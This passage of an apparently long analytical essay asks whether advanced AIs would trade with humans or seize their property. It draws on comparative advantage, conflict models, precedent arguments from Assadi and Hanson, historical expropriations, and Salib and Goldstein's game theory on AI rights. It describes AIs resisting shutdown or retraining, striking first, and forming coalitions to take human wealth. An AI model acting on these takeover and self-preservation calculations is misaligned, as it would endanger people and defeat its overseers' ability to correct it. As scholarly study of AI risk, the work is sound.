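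The arithmetic is right. Both countries gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time Freedonia needs for one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any price between those figures benefits both countries, regardless of how fast Freedonia makes both goods. They trade at two buns per hot dog.

But the example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist and keep its land. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. It might save much more if it could easily remove the Sylvanians and use their fields.

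*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same point with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and saves the 20 it would have spent on a video, so it gains 10 joules. If it took the person's energy instead, it would gain 10,000 joules, enough to make 500 videos.

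If the AI would lose only this trade by failing, it should try to steal whenever its chance of success was above one in 1,000. The post suggests that odds of one in 50,000 could be enough, but this leaves out the gains from trade that the AI would give up. An AI that would lose a thousand times what it hoped to steal if it failed would need a better than 99.9 per cent chance of success. Barnett's argument therefore depends much more on what AIs stand to lose than on what humans can sell them.

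### Horses and wages

Comparative advantage doesn't ensure that the weaker party can earn a living either. Yudkowsky's example is the horse. After cars arrived, a horse was sometimes worth less to its owner than the hay it ate, and the number of horses in America fell by more than three-quarters over the following decades. This doesn't contradict the theory, because horses never bargained with their owners and couldn't leave to live on their own land, but it does show what can happen to a worker who owns nothing.

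*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans will fare better than horses did because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. Humans can specialise in different work and keep finding new ways to fit into automated production. They will also control the wealth that automation creates, which horses never did, but this protects humans only as long as they keep that wealth.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* predicts that people will specialise in work that needs judgement, such as the harder parts of a radiologist's job, while AIs read routine scans. It also acknowledges that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. A person could have a comparative advantage in a job that pays $1 a day but need $5 a day for food.

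The skills people sell could also deteriorate. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries that competition from AI will discourage people from learning and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from. Replacing people with machines might eventually take less energy than employing them, even where people have a comparative advantage. Carvalho mainly worries about how human elites would then treat everyone else, since the owners of the machines would no longer depend on other people's work.

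### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but a stranger can't expect Arnault to hand over $77 just because he can afford it. The stranger also couldn't sell him an Oreo for $77, because Arnault can buy one elsewhere for much less.

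Yudkowsky argued that Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and that the size of the solar system therefore protects people only if the AI cares about them. Commenters objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity, but that is consistent with this narrower point. An AI that did care about people could keep them alive with very little of its resources. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

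The analogy is weaker as an argument that AIs would attack. Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, but he doesn't rob them of it either, because he would lose more than $77 by doing so. One commenter compared humanity to Costa Rica. The United States could easily invade it, but would lose more than it gained. Showing that conquest would take few resources is therefore not enough, because the gains might be smaller still.

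Another commenter replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology would lose practically nothing by using force. In a scenario Yudkowsky has often described, such an AI kills everyone with a virus or microscopic machines before anyone can respond. The first commenter expected the technology to develop gradually and spread, so that humans and other AIs would have defences by then. They largely agreed that an AI should weigh the losses from using force against the gains, but disagreed about whether one AI could get far enough ahead to make those losses almost disappear.

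### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. This is a reply to people who doubt that AIs would trade with us, who often point out that we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. In return they could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, which is much harder for people.

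People can kill ants and take their few crumbs, but they can't force ants to clean a pipe. They also can't explain the job to an ant or rely on it to remember a promise. Grace thinks it is misleading to compare humans dealing with AIs to ants dealing with humans, because AIs can talk to us.

The comparison is also too favourable to humans, as Grace recognises, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything that humans can. Humans could still offer to get out of the way. Grace notes that we would gain even if we could only tell ants to leave the house in exchange for honey or their lives. An AI might similarly pay people to leave land it wanted. If the alternative was death, though, the offer would be a threat by Nozick's test, and hardly peaceful outcompetition.

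A participant in the debate under *Comparative Advantage and AI* adds that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade with them. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side must still prefer to trade.

### When fighting pays better than producing

Economists usually assume that property is secure and that protecting it costs nothing. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) drop these assumptions and study people who can produce things or fight over what others produce. Fighting includes lobbying and lawsuits as well as war. When people can fight, prices depend partly on who is more powerful, and the cost of protecting goods can prevent trade altogether.

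Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a simple model, based on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which two sides divide their resources between guns and goods and then fight over all the goods. Suppose one side has 60 units of resources and the other 140. They are equally productive, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. Both sides then put 50 units into guns. The poorer side produces 10 units of goods and the richer side 90, but each can expect to end up with 50.

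Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side fights harder because it has more to gain from the other's goods than from its own production. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith add that the richer side pulls further ahead only when fighting is decisive enough, meaning that an advantage in weapons brings a large enough advantage in the outcome.

Higher productivity also makes fighting less attractive. In the same model, a side that is four times as productive as its rival builds half as many guns, because it gives up more goods to make each one, so it wins only a third of the time. This might restrain a very productive AI, but only if it doesn't have an equally large advantage in making weapons.

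The paradox could give humans some protection even when the gap is much larger. Suppose AIs have 1,000 units of resources, humans have 10, and each AI gun is as effective as 1,000 human guns. By the same method, humans spend everything on guns and AIs spend about 3 units. AIs end up with about 994 units and humans with about 3. Both would have been richer if each could safely keep what it produced. But in this model, the sides fight only over finished goods, and each keeps its original land and labour. AIs that could take the land permanently would have much more to gain.

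Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, go further and remove the costs of fighting. In their model, everyone knows who is stronger, and the stronger take whatever they want from the weaker without a struggle. But each person can consume only so much. Suppose three people share ten loaves and each can eat at most four. The strongest takes four, the next takes four, and the weakest gets two. If each could eat six, the weakest would get nothing.

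Piccione and Rubinstein prove that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in the jungle. For example, the outcome can be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain from a change without someone else losing. So we can't conclude from efficiency that people are trading rather than robbing one another. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) also includes nonphysical forms of power, such as rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm, and AIs might have plenty of the last two.

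The weakest person in the jungle lives on what the others don't want, so it matters whether AIs would ever have enough. Yudkowsky thinks some would always want more, because a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also points to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. A commenter replied that some game-playing programs stop taking more territory once they are sure to win. But a few contented AIs would not protect humans from an ambitious one unless they were willing and able to stop it.

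### When trade protects the weak

Trade protects the weak most when they have something that taking it by force would destroy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* observes that most of a modern country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. As long as AIs need human skills, a war would destroy much of what they wanted. Once AIs can do all the work themselves, humans' most valuable possessions may be land, minerals and sunlight, which a war would leave largely intact. The weak also need enough income from work or property to live on, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

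Courts can make it expensive to take property even from a weak owner. Skaperdas and Vaidya offer a formula for lawsuits in which the chance of winning depends on both sides' spending and on how well the court recognises the truth. Suppose an AI firm claims a villager's land and spends ten times as much on the case. If the court can't tell a good claim from a bad one, the villager has a 9 per cent chance of keeping the land. If the court gives the rightful owner's evidence nine times the weight of the firm's, the chance rises to 47 per cent. But if the firm spends 1,000 times as much as the villager, the chance falls below 1 per cent even in that court.

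An AI certain to win a war against humans would gain wealth by attacking whenever humans own a larger share of the world's wealth than the war would destroy. If humans own 1 per cent and the war would destroy 2 per cent, they are safe from an AI that cares only about wealth. If better weapons reduce the destruction to 0.1 per cent, humans are safe only if their share has fallen below that. As their share shrinks, the AI has less to gain from war, but better weapons could reduce the destruction even faster. Humans' safety would then depend on deterrents that don't weaken as weapons improve, such as the loss of other AIs' trust.

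## Reputation and precedent as protection for human property

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought people should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing people wanted. In Hume's view, property rules exist because they are useful, and the strong gain nothing by respecting the property of those who can never hurt them.

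Gentleness may not protect the weak well. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over the Indians had tempted them to abandon humanity as well as justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that humanity in Hume's sense can't reliably protect the powerless, because people may feel for anyone who suffers but mostly help those close to them.

Hume also wrote that men acting together are strong enough to deny women all property, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. Humans might similarly be safe among much stronger AIs if the AIs had their own reasons not to unite against them.

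### One law for humans and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that humans needn't care much what robots want if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. His students mostly wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop wanted robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He compared humans to retirees abroad, who don't choose a country because its people are short and sickly or because of how those people answer a values survey.

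A foreigner's property is safer when the same law covers locals, because locals who weaken the courts that protect it also weaken the protection of their own. But a law can make exceptions. In 1913 California barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, most of them Japanese, from owning farmland, without weakening anyone else's title. Hanson recognised the related danger that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

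In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel compares AIs to working taxpayers and humans to pensioners. He estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes give up about a fifth of their pay to support old people. They do this without loving the recipients, because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse. But pensioners vote, and taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. AIs will never become human, so they would need some other reason to think that a rule against robbing humans also protects AIs.

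### Why robbing humans might frighten AIs

Guive Assadi argues that any AI that sees others rob humans will wonder whether it is next. His example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the other states leave Alaska alone mainly because seizing its property would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. Owners would fear losing what they had, and people would stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy.

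Assadi's evidence is Russia's collapse after the Bolsheviks seized most of its land and factories. On AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The civil war Russia was fighting at the time explains part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from nearly everyone who produced anything, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when the strong rob one idle group and spare the rest.

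Assadi's argument doesn't require humans to be useful, because an AI that stole from them would lose the trust of other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AIs would value a system of rights as protection against one another as well as against humans. Assadi's argument also doesn't require AIs to have human instincts. He notes that many hunter-gatherers had little private property, and that bands would mock, exile or even kill a skilled hunter who refused to share. He concludes that strong property rights spread because large societies need them to coordinate, and he expects a large society of AIs to need them too.

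### Other rules that AIs might settle on

As Assadi acknowledges, this only works if AIs can't easily agree on a different rule about who may own things. He considers three alternatives.

In one scenario, a single supreme AI owns everything. Precedent would not restrain such an AI, but Assadi thinks this scenario is unlikely because he doubts there will be a software explosion.

AIs might instead reserve property rights for agents that are superb at coordinating. If these agents could always strike deals and keep them, they would have much less use for a general rule against theft. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide their strengths or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. For example, two AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon coordinates far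 better than an ice cream seller on the beach, yet doesn't rob him. But Amazon would have to answer to the police if it did, and the police might also be AIs in an economy run by AIs.

The last alternative is a system in which only AIs can own property. Assadi sees no reason for AIs to unite to exclude humans when they could form alliances that include them. He thinks AIs are more likely to unite in this way if people deny them all rights, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. This is part of his case for letting AIs own property, which Salib and Goldstein also favour as a way to avert war.

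Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could easily agree to exclude humans. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people don't conclude a farmer is a thief when they see him take eggs from his hen. AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or build a successor that they all trust, neither of which humans could do reliably.

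Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If AIs have to judge one another by past behaviour, they can learn something about an AI from its theft from humans, but they would learn much less from it if they could read each other's intentions.

The hen is also an easy case because everyone agrees that hens own nothing. In Assadi's scenario, AIs would have spent decades buying land and shares from humans under the same laws. An AI that had bought its data centre from a human would have some reason to worry if other AIs decided that humans had never owned anything.

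### When respecting property pays

A simple model of repeated dealings shows how strong this fear has to be. Let *G* be what an AI gains by seizing human property, and *L* the trade it loses in each later period if other AIs treat the seizure as a precedent and shun it. The discount factor *δ* is how much the AI values something next period compared with having it now, and *q* is the chance that others do treat the seizure as a precedent. Respecting human property pays if

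*q* × *δL* / (1 − *δ*) > *G*

Suppose the AI would gain 100 once by seizing human property, but would lose 2 in trade each later period if others shunned it for doing so. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost trade is worth 0.99 × 2 ÷ 0.01 = 198. If others are certain to shun the AI, it should therefore leave humans alone. If the chance is only 30 per cent, the expected loss is about 59, and the AI gains by seizing the property. The break-even chance is about 51 per cent.

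| Case | Value of the trade at risk | Chance of being shunned needed to deter the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 100, loss 2 a period | 198 | 51% |
| Loss rises to 20 a period | 1,980 | 5% |
| AI takes only a tenth as much | 198 | 5% |
| AI has a 2% chance each period of losing its stake in the future | 65 | No chance is high enough |

The second row is the most favourable to Assadi. As the AI economy grows, trade among AIs may become worth far more than anything humans own, so even a small risk of losing it would strongly deter an AI from stealing from humans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* adds that a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to human resources would have little reason to steal.

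But the loss also depends on how many AIs take part, and a large enough coalition would lose little by damaging its reputation with outsiders. If the thieves normally do 90 per cent of their trade with one another, they can keep that trade and lose only the other 10 per cent. A loss of 20 a period then falls to 2, and the break-even chance goes back up to 51 per cent.

The outsiders also have to be willing to punish the thieves, which means giving up profitable trade. Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that citizens have to coordinate to defend their rights against a government, and that their differences make this hard without some central organisation. Medieval merchants had this problem with rulers who cheated foreigners, since other merchants were often happy to take the victims' place. Organised boycotts worked better. In 1358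 the Hanseatic League, an alliance of mostly German trading towns, moved its business out of Bruges and returned two years later after winning back its privileges.

### Objections from the AXRP interview

In February 2026 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Assadi that working AIs could agree to rob only those who do nothing useful, and then each of them could feel safe. Assadi answered that these AIs wouldn't be useful forever. As better models arrived, older ones would have to live on their savings, which would give them the same reason as Hanson's ageing ems to protect the idle.

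Filan then asked about AIs that never become obsolete, perhaps because they are already as good as technology allows. Suppose they do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the strong ones robbed humans. But the strong ones could also seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might blow up their data centre first, and that the economy would still need small, cheap models for simple jobs. Neither was sure how easy it would be for AIs to destroy their own hardware.

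They also argued about animals. People kill pigs without worrying that AIs might later follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anybody's rights, and that most people have never thought about being at the mercy of AIs, whereas every AI will know that more capable ones are coming. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have thought about it a great deal, and most of them aren't vegetarians. Assadi said he might have to reconsider his own diet. This is weak evidence about AIs, but it suggests that one can foresee stronger successors without trying to set them a good example.

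AIs might also invent a way of cooperating that is as far beyond language as language is beyond animal signals. Assadi expects that some useful AIs would be unable to join in and would share humans' fear of exclusion. He also thinks people might upgrade themselves enough to take part.

Filan's most worrying scenario was a chain reaction, in which one AI tries to take human property and the others then have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 AIs independently had only a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another. Policing would work best if they stopped the first thief before its success changed what everyone else expected.

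Assadi still expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property. He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### What happened to other owners

The strong have often robbed one group and spared others. If Assadi is right, the owners they spared should have become less secure, or at least feared that they would.

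Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 English monasteries and other religious houses and took their land. He started with the smaller houses, under an act that praised the larger ones, whose abbots sat in the House of Lords. Within four years he had closed the larger ones too. In 1547 his son's government took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Religious owners therefore had good reason to fear the precedent.

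Lay landowners benefited when Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land, because the Crown sold them most of it. The sales gave them a stake in the seizure, and when the Catholic queen Mary I restored the Pope's authority in the 1550s, Parliament made sure that they kept the land.

Indian removal in the United States is harder to interpret. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and would sell the rest, partly under coercion. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson still broke the government's agreements with them and other nations, and drove them west in the 1830s. Assadi thinks this was irrational even for a selfish government, because tribes further west learned not to trust its offers and fought harder. The war to remove the Seminoles from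 Florida, from 1835 to 1842, cost the United States at least $30 million.

But the tribes who drew this lesson were Indians too. Georgia gave away Cherokee land to white settlers in a lottery, and there is little sign that white landowners elsewhere felt less safe. The Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and, in 1832, a favourable ruling from the Supreme Court, but sharing institutions with their stronger neighbours did not save them. Indians continued to lose land after removal. Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots in 1887, and Indian landholdings then fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

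Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which total expropriation was profitable. British colonists arrived in 1803, killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the fighting of the 1820s, and then removed most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. He attributes this outcome to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared property system and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last point is doubtful, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with Aboriginal leaders and persuaded them to leave by making promises that the government broke. The lack of a shared property system seems more important. Colonial law had never recognised Aboriginal ownership, so colonists could take the land without casting doubt on their own titles.

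Uganda fits Assadi's argument best. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave, and his government handed many of their shops and factories to soldiers and supporters. Within months he was seizing British companies. In 1975 he decreed that all land belonged to the state and turned freeholds into leases, including those held by Africans.

Amin had taken power in a coup and killed many opponents before he expelled the Asians, so his general lawlessness may explain the later seizures better than the precedent does. Uganda's economy also suffered because the expulsion removed the people who had run many of its businesses. AIs that no longer needed human skills would not have that problem.

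In these cases, the owners in most danger were usually those who most resembled the victims. Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) finds the same pattern in contracts that governments of developing countries have broken with multinational companies since 1990. Companies tend to leave or invest elsewhere when the victim shares their nationality, but otherwise they rarely react in ways that hurt the government. Wellhausen explains that companies from the victim's country see the broken contract as a warning, while other foreign companies seem indifferent.

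Governments therefore have more freedom to break contracts when their investors come from many countries. This complicates Assadi's view that a variety of AIs would make humans safer. Variety makes it harder for AIs to unite, but it may also let each kind ignore what happens to the others. If AIs thought of "human" as a nationality, *q* might be well below the 51 per cent needed in the first example.

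### When 51 people outgrow 49

The strong might also worry about precedent among themselves. In Forethought's work on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If bigger economies grow faster, 51 of them can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 far behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

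The bloc then shrinks from 26 to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, so each of the original 51 members has about a 96 per cent chance of ending up with almost nothing. Someone who cares only about their expected share should still join, because the 51 start with 1 per cent each and end up with nearly everything between them. If all are equally likely to survive each split, each member's expected share almost doubles. Someone who values wealth by its square root should refuse, because a small chance of owning half the world doesn't make up for the likely loss. Fear of precedent therefore restrains risk-averse AIs much more than those that value every unit of wealth equally.

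Davidson gives several reasons why the fear might not deter a group. Some groups accept the risk, as plotters do when they stage a coup that might inspire another against them. A shared ideology could reassure members that no smaller group will find an equally strong reason to break away. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. If the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split. Davidson finds the reasons based on ideology and government power the most convincing.

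All of these could apply to AIs that rob humans. They might share a belief that only AIs deserve property, or answer to one AI government. Binding promises would be especially dangerous for humans, because AIs could agree to take human property once and never take one another's. As AIs became better at keeping promises to each other, they would have less need to treat humans well to feel safe.

### What would have to be true

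Fear of setting a precedent can protect humans only if there are many AIs and no coalition of them can do without the rest. Those outside the coalition must also notice a seizure and act together against it, even when offered a share. They must care enough about the future to give up an immediate gain, and they must not hate humans enough to accept a loss to hurt them. Even if all these conditions held, the protection could fail against a series of seizures, each too small to provoke a boycott.

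The hardest condition to meet may be that AIs see what happens to humans as a warning to themselves. Humans could make this more likely by owning property through the same funds, companies and courts as AIs, so that it would be hard to write a rule taking human property without threatening AI property too. Their most useful allies would probably be obsolete AIs living on their savings, which would be in nearly the same position as humans living on theirs. Even so, a shared position might not be enough. In 1536, the abbots of the larger English monasteries had at least as much in common with the smaller houses, and had seats in Parliament, but they did not stop the act that dissolved the smaller houses.

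## The human temptation to seize AI wealth

In the early decades of peaceful outcompetition, AIs might resemble the English monasteries more than humans would. They would own a great deal but have even less say than the abbots did in the parliaments that could take it. Zvi observes that societies have often expropriated groups with a large share of the wealth and little power. He was warning humans about AIs, but the warning also applies to AIs while humans still have the votes and the armies.

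Suppose the world's wealth is $400 trillion and AIs own 95 per cent of it. Eight billion people own the rest, an average of $2,500 each. A party that promised to confiscate the AIs' property and share it out equally could offer everyone another $47,500, as long as the property kept its value once humans owned it.

Barnett argued that AIs would trade rather than revolt. A commenter replied that if AIs could own property but took no part in politics, and gathered more than 95 per cent of all capital within a few years, there would be a serious risk that human governments would expropriate it or tax it away. The commenter added that giving AIs political power might mean scrapping one person, one vote, which would look more like an abrupt deal between two powers, one that might not last, than a smooth inheritance of existing institutions. Barnett agreed that this was a problem and thought it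 a much better reason to expect a violent takeover than the usual ones, though he was somewhat more hopeful that institutions could adapt. Another commenter pointed out that people with armies have often taken or heavily taxed the property of people without them, and that the owners may then decide they need armies of their own.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

A bargain that would benefit both sides can fail because one side cannot guarantee that it will honor the deal later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why states start preventive wars against rivals that are growing stronger.

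Suppose AIs would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance in ten years, and that a war at either date would destroy a fifth of the world's wealth. Humans who fight now can expect 56 per cent of today's wealth. If they wait ten years, AIs could expect 64 per cent from fighting and would accept no less, so humans could keep at most 36 per cent. AIs could promise now to leave humans 60 per cent for ever, but in ten years nothing would force them to keep that promise. Humans who cared only about their wealth would therefore do better to attack now, and AIs that understood this would have a reason to strike first.

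Economic growth can remove the motive to seize AI wealth. If the economy grew by more than 56 per cent in those ten years, 36 per cent of the later total would be worth more than 56 per cent of the present one. If AIs drove the hardest possible bargain and left humans only 16 per cent, the economy would have to grow to three and a half times its size for that share to be worth as much. An AI boom could easily produce that much growth, so humans may gain more by leaving AIs alone even as AI wealth becomes more tempting to seize.

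### Salib and Goldstein's state of nature

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the danger as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to shut the old one down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Police and governments would then side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable humans in general. The company gets all the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

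"Attack" in this model means any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

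If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them instead of 6,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, only the order of the payoffs matters. That order follows from assuming that the winner takes whatever survives, that attackers fare better than defenders, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

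### Why a promise of good treatment isn't enough

Humans might promise never to delete AIs or rewrite their goals, but still make them work mostly for human ends. Salib and Goldstein model such a promise like this:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

In this scenario, humans exploit the AIs, and the AIs obey because obeying gives them a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better by attacking than by keeping the peace.

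The peace is also fragile. AIs will obey only if they receive more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting AIs to ignoring them only if humans receive more than 3,000. Humans can satisfy both conditions only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no promise of this kind can solve it.

AIs would also have good reason not to believe the promise. Whatever they received under it would come from humans, so humans would gain by breaking it, and if AIs were getting stronger, humans would want to break it soon. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would fail too, because no court would be left to enforce it once one side had won.

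### Trades small enough for a court

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A single trade is also a prisoner's dilemma if nobody enforces it, because the buyer can take the goods without paying and the seller can take the money without delivering. In this table, the buyer's payoff comes first.

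| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller doesn't deliver | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating. With one, the victim can sue, and the court makes the cheat pay what the deal was worth. After legal fees, each side ends up with a payoff of 2, compared with 3 if both keep the bargain, so both prefer to keep it. A court can enforce the contract because the trade is small and both sides will still be there afterwards.

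An AI gains little from contracts if its owner can take its earnings, so it also needs property rights. It must also be able to sue people who damage it, or a customer could threaten to wreck its computers unless it lowered its price. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

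The last step combines war and trade in one repeated game. In each round, both sides can trade and earn 3, or either can attack and end the game.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have gained by attacking. Humans and AIs can thus replace one large gamble with many small deals that are each worth keeping.

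Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved a group that was on course to own nearly everything.

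### How much patience and trust this takes

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the players are patient. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, trading forever is worth about 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth only 3,000. If the two sides trade daily, they can discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but if they trade weekly, the limit is about 3 per cent. An AI that expects its developer to replace it in six months has about 182 daily trades left, worth 546 in total.

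Each side also has to trust the other. The final table is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but a player who expects an attack should still attack, so both mutual peace and mutual attack are stable. If trade is worth *V* in the long run, a player should choose it only if the probability that the other side will do the same is above 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000). This threshold is 99.9 per cent when *V* is 5,001, 50 per cent at 6,000, and about 17 per cent at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore have a good case if trade is worth far more than conquest, but reaching round 1,667 would not be enough to make peace safe.

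The article's appendix works through a three-round version of the game. Each side earns 4 per round of cooperation, 10 for an unopposed attack, and 2 if both attack. Cooperating in all three rounds earns 12, which beats 10. But an attacker's total is 10 no matter which round it attacks in, as though it lost everything it had earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, attacking in the third round would bring it 18. Both sides would then plan to attack in the third round and, knowing that, would attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein say that in the full game nobody can know in advance which round will be the last, and cooperation seems to depend mostly on that condition.

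### When the trading might stop

In episode 44 of AXRP, in June 2025, Filan pressed Salib on this condition. He cited an argument he attributed to von Neumann that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do it today. AIs are easier to improve than people, so both sides might foresee a day when AIs have no more use for humans, and each might try to strike first.

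Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about this. He agreed that if trade were predictably going to end soon, war would probably start now, but he said countries mostly behave as though trade will continue indefinitely. The same can hold between humans and AIs only if neither side is sure that trade will end. Filan joked that people should therefore avoid looking into the question, or at least not tell the AIs what they found.

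How long humans stay useful to AIs may depend on what AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. If it is short of energy, it has no reason to pay them, because people need energy too and do the work less efficiently. Filan added that explaining a job to a human might be more trouble than doing it, and Salib accepted that this could happen. Assadi's argument from precedent, which he made to Filan in 2026, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on human work.

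The model also treats humans and AIs as two united players, though one frightened government could attack while all the others wanted peace, and so could one AI. Salib told Filan that the model was very simple and that he would like computational game theorists to test more realistic ones. The model covers only moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of winning a war but would risk serious losses. It also assumes that judges, police and companies will follow the law in the short run, even when a different rule would suit them better.

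### Whether rights would arm the AIs

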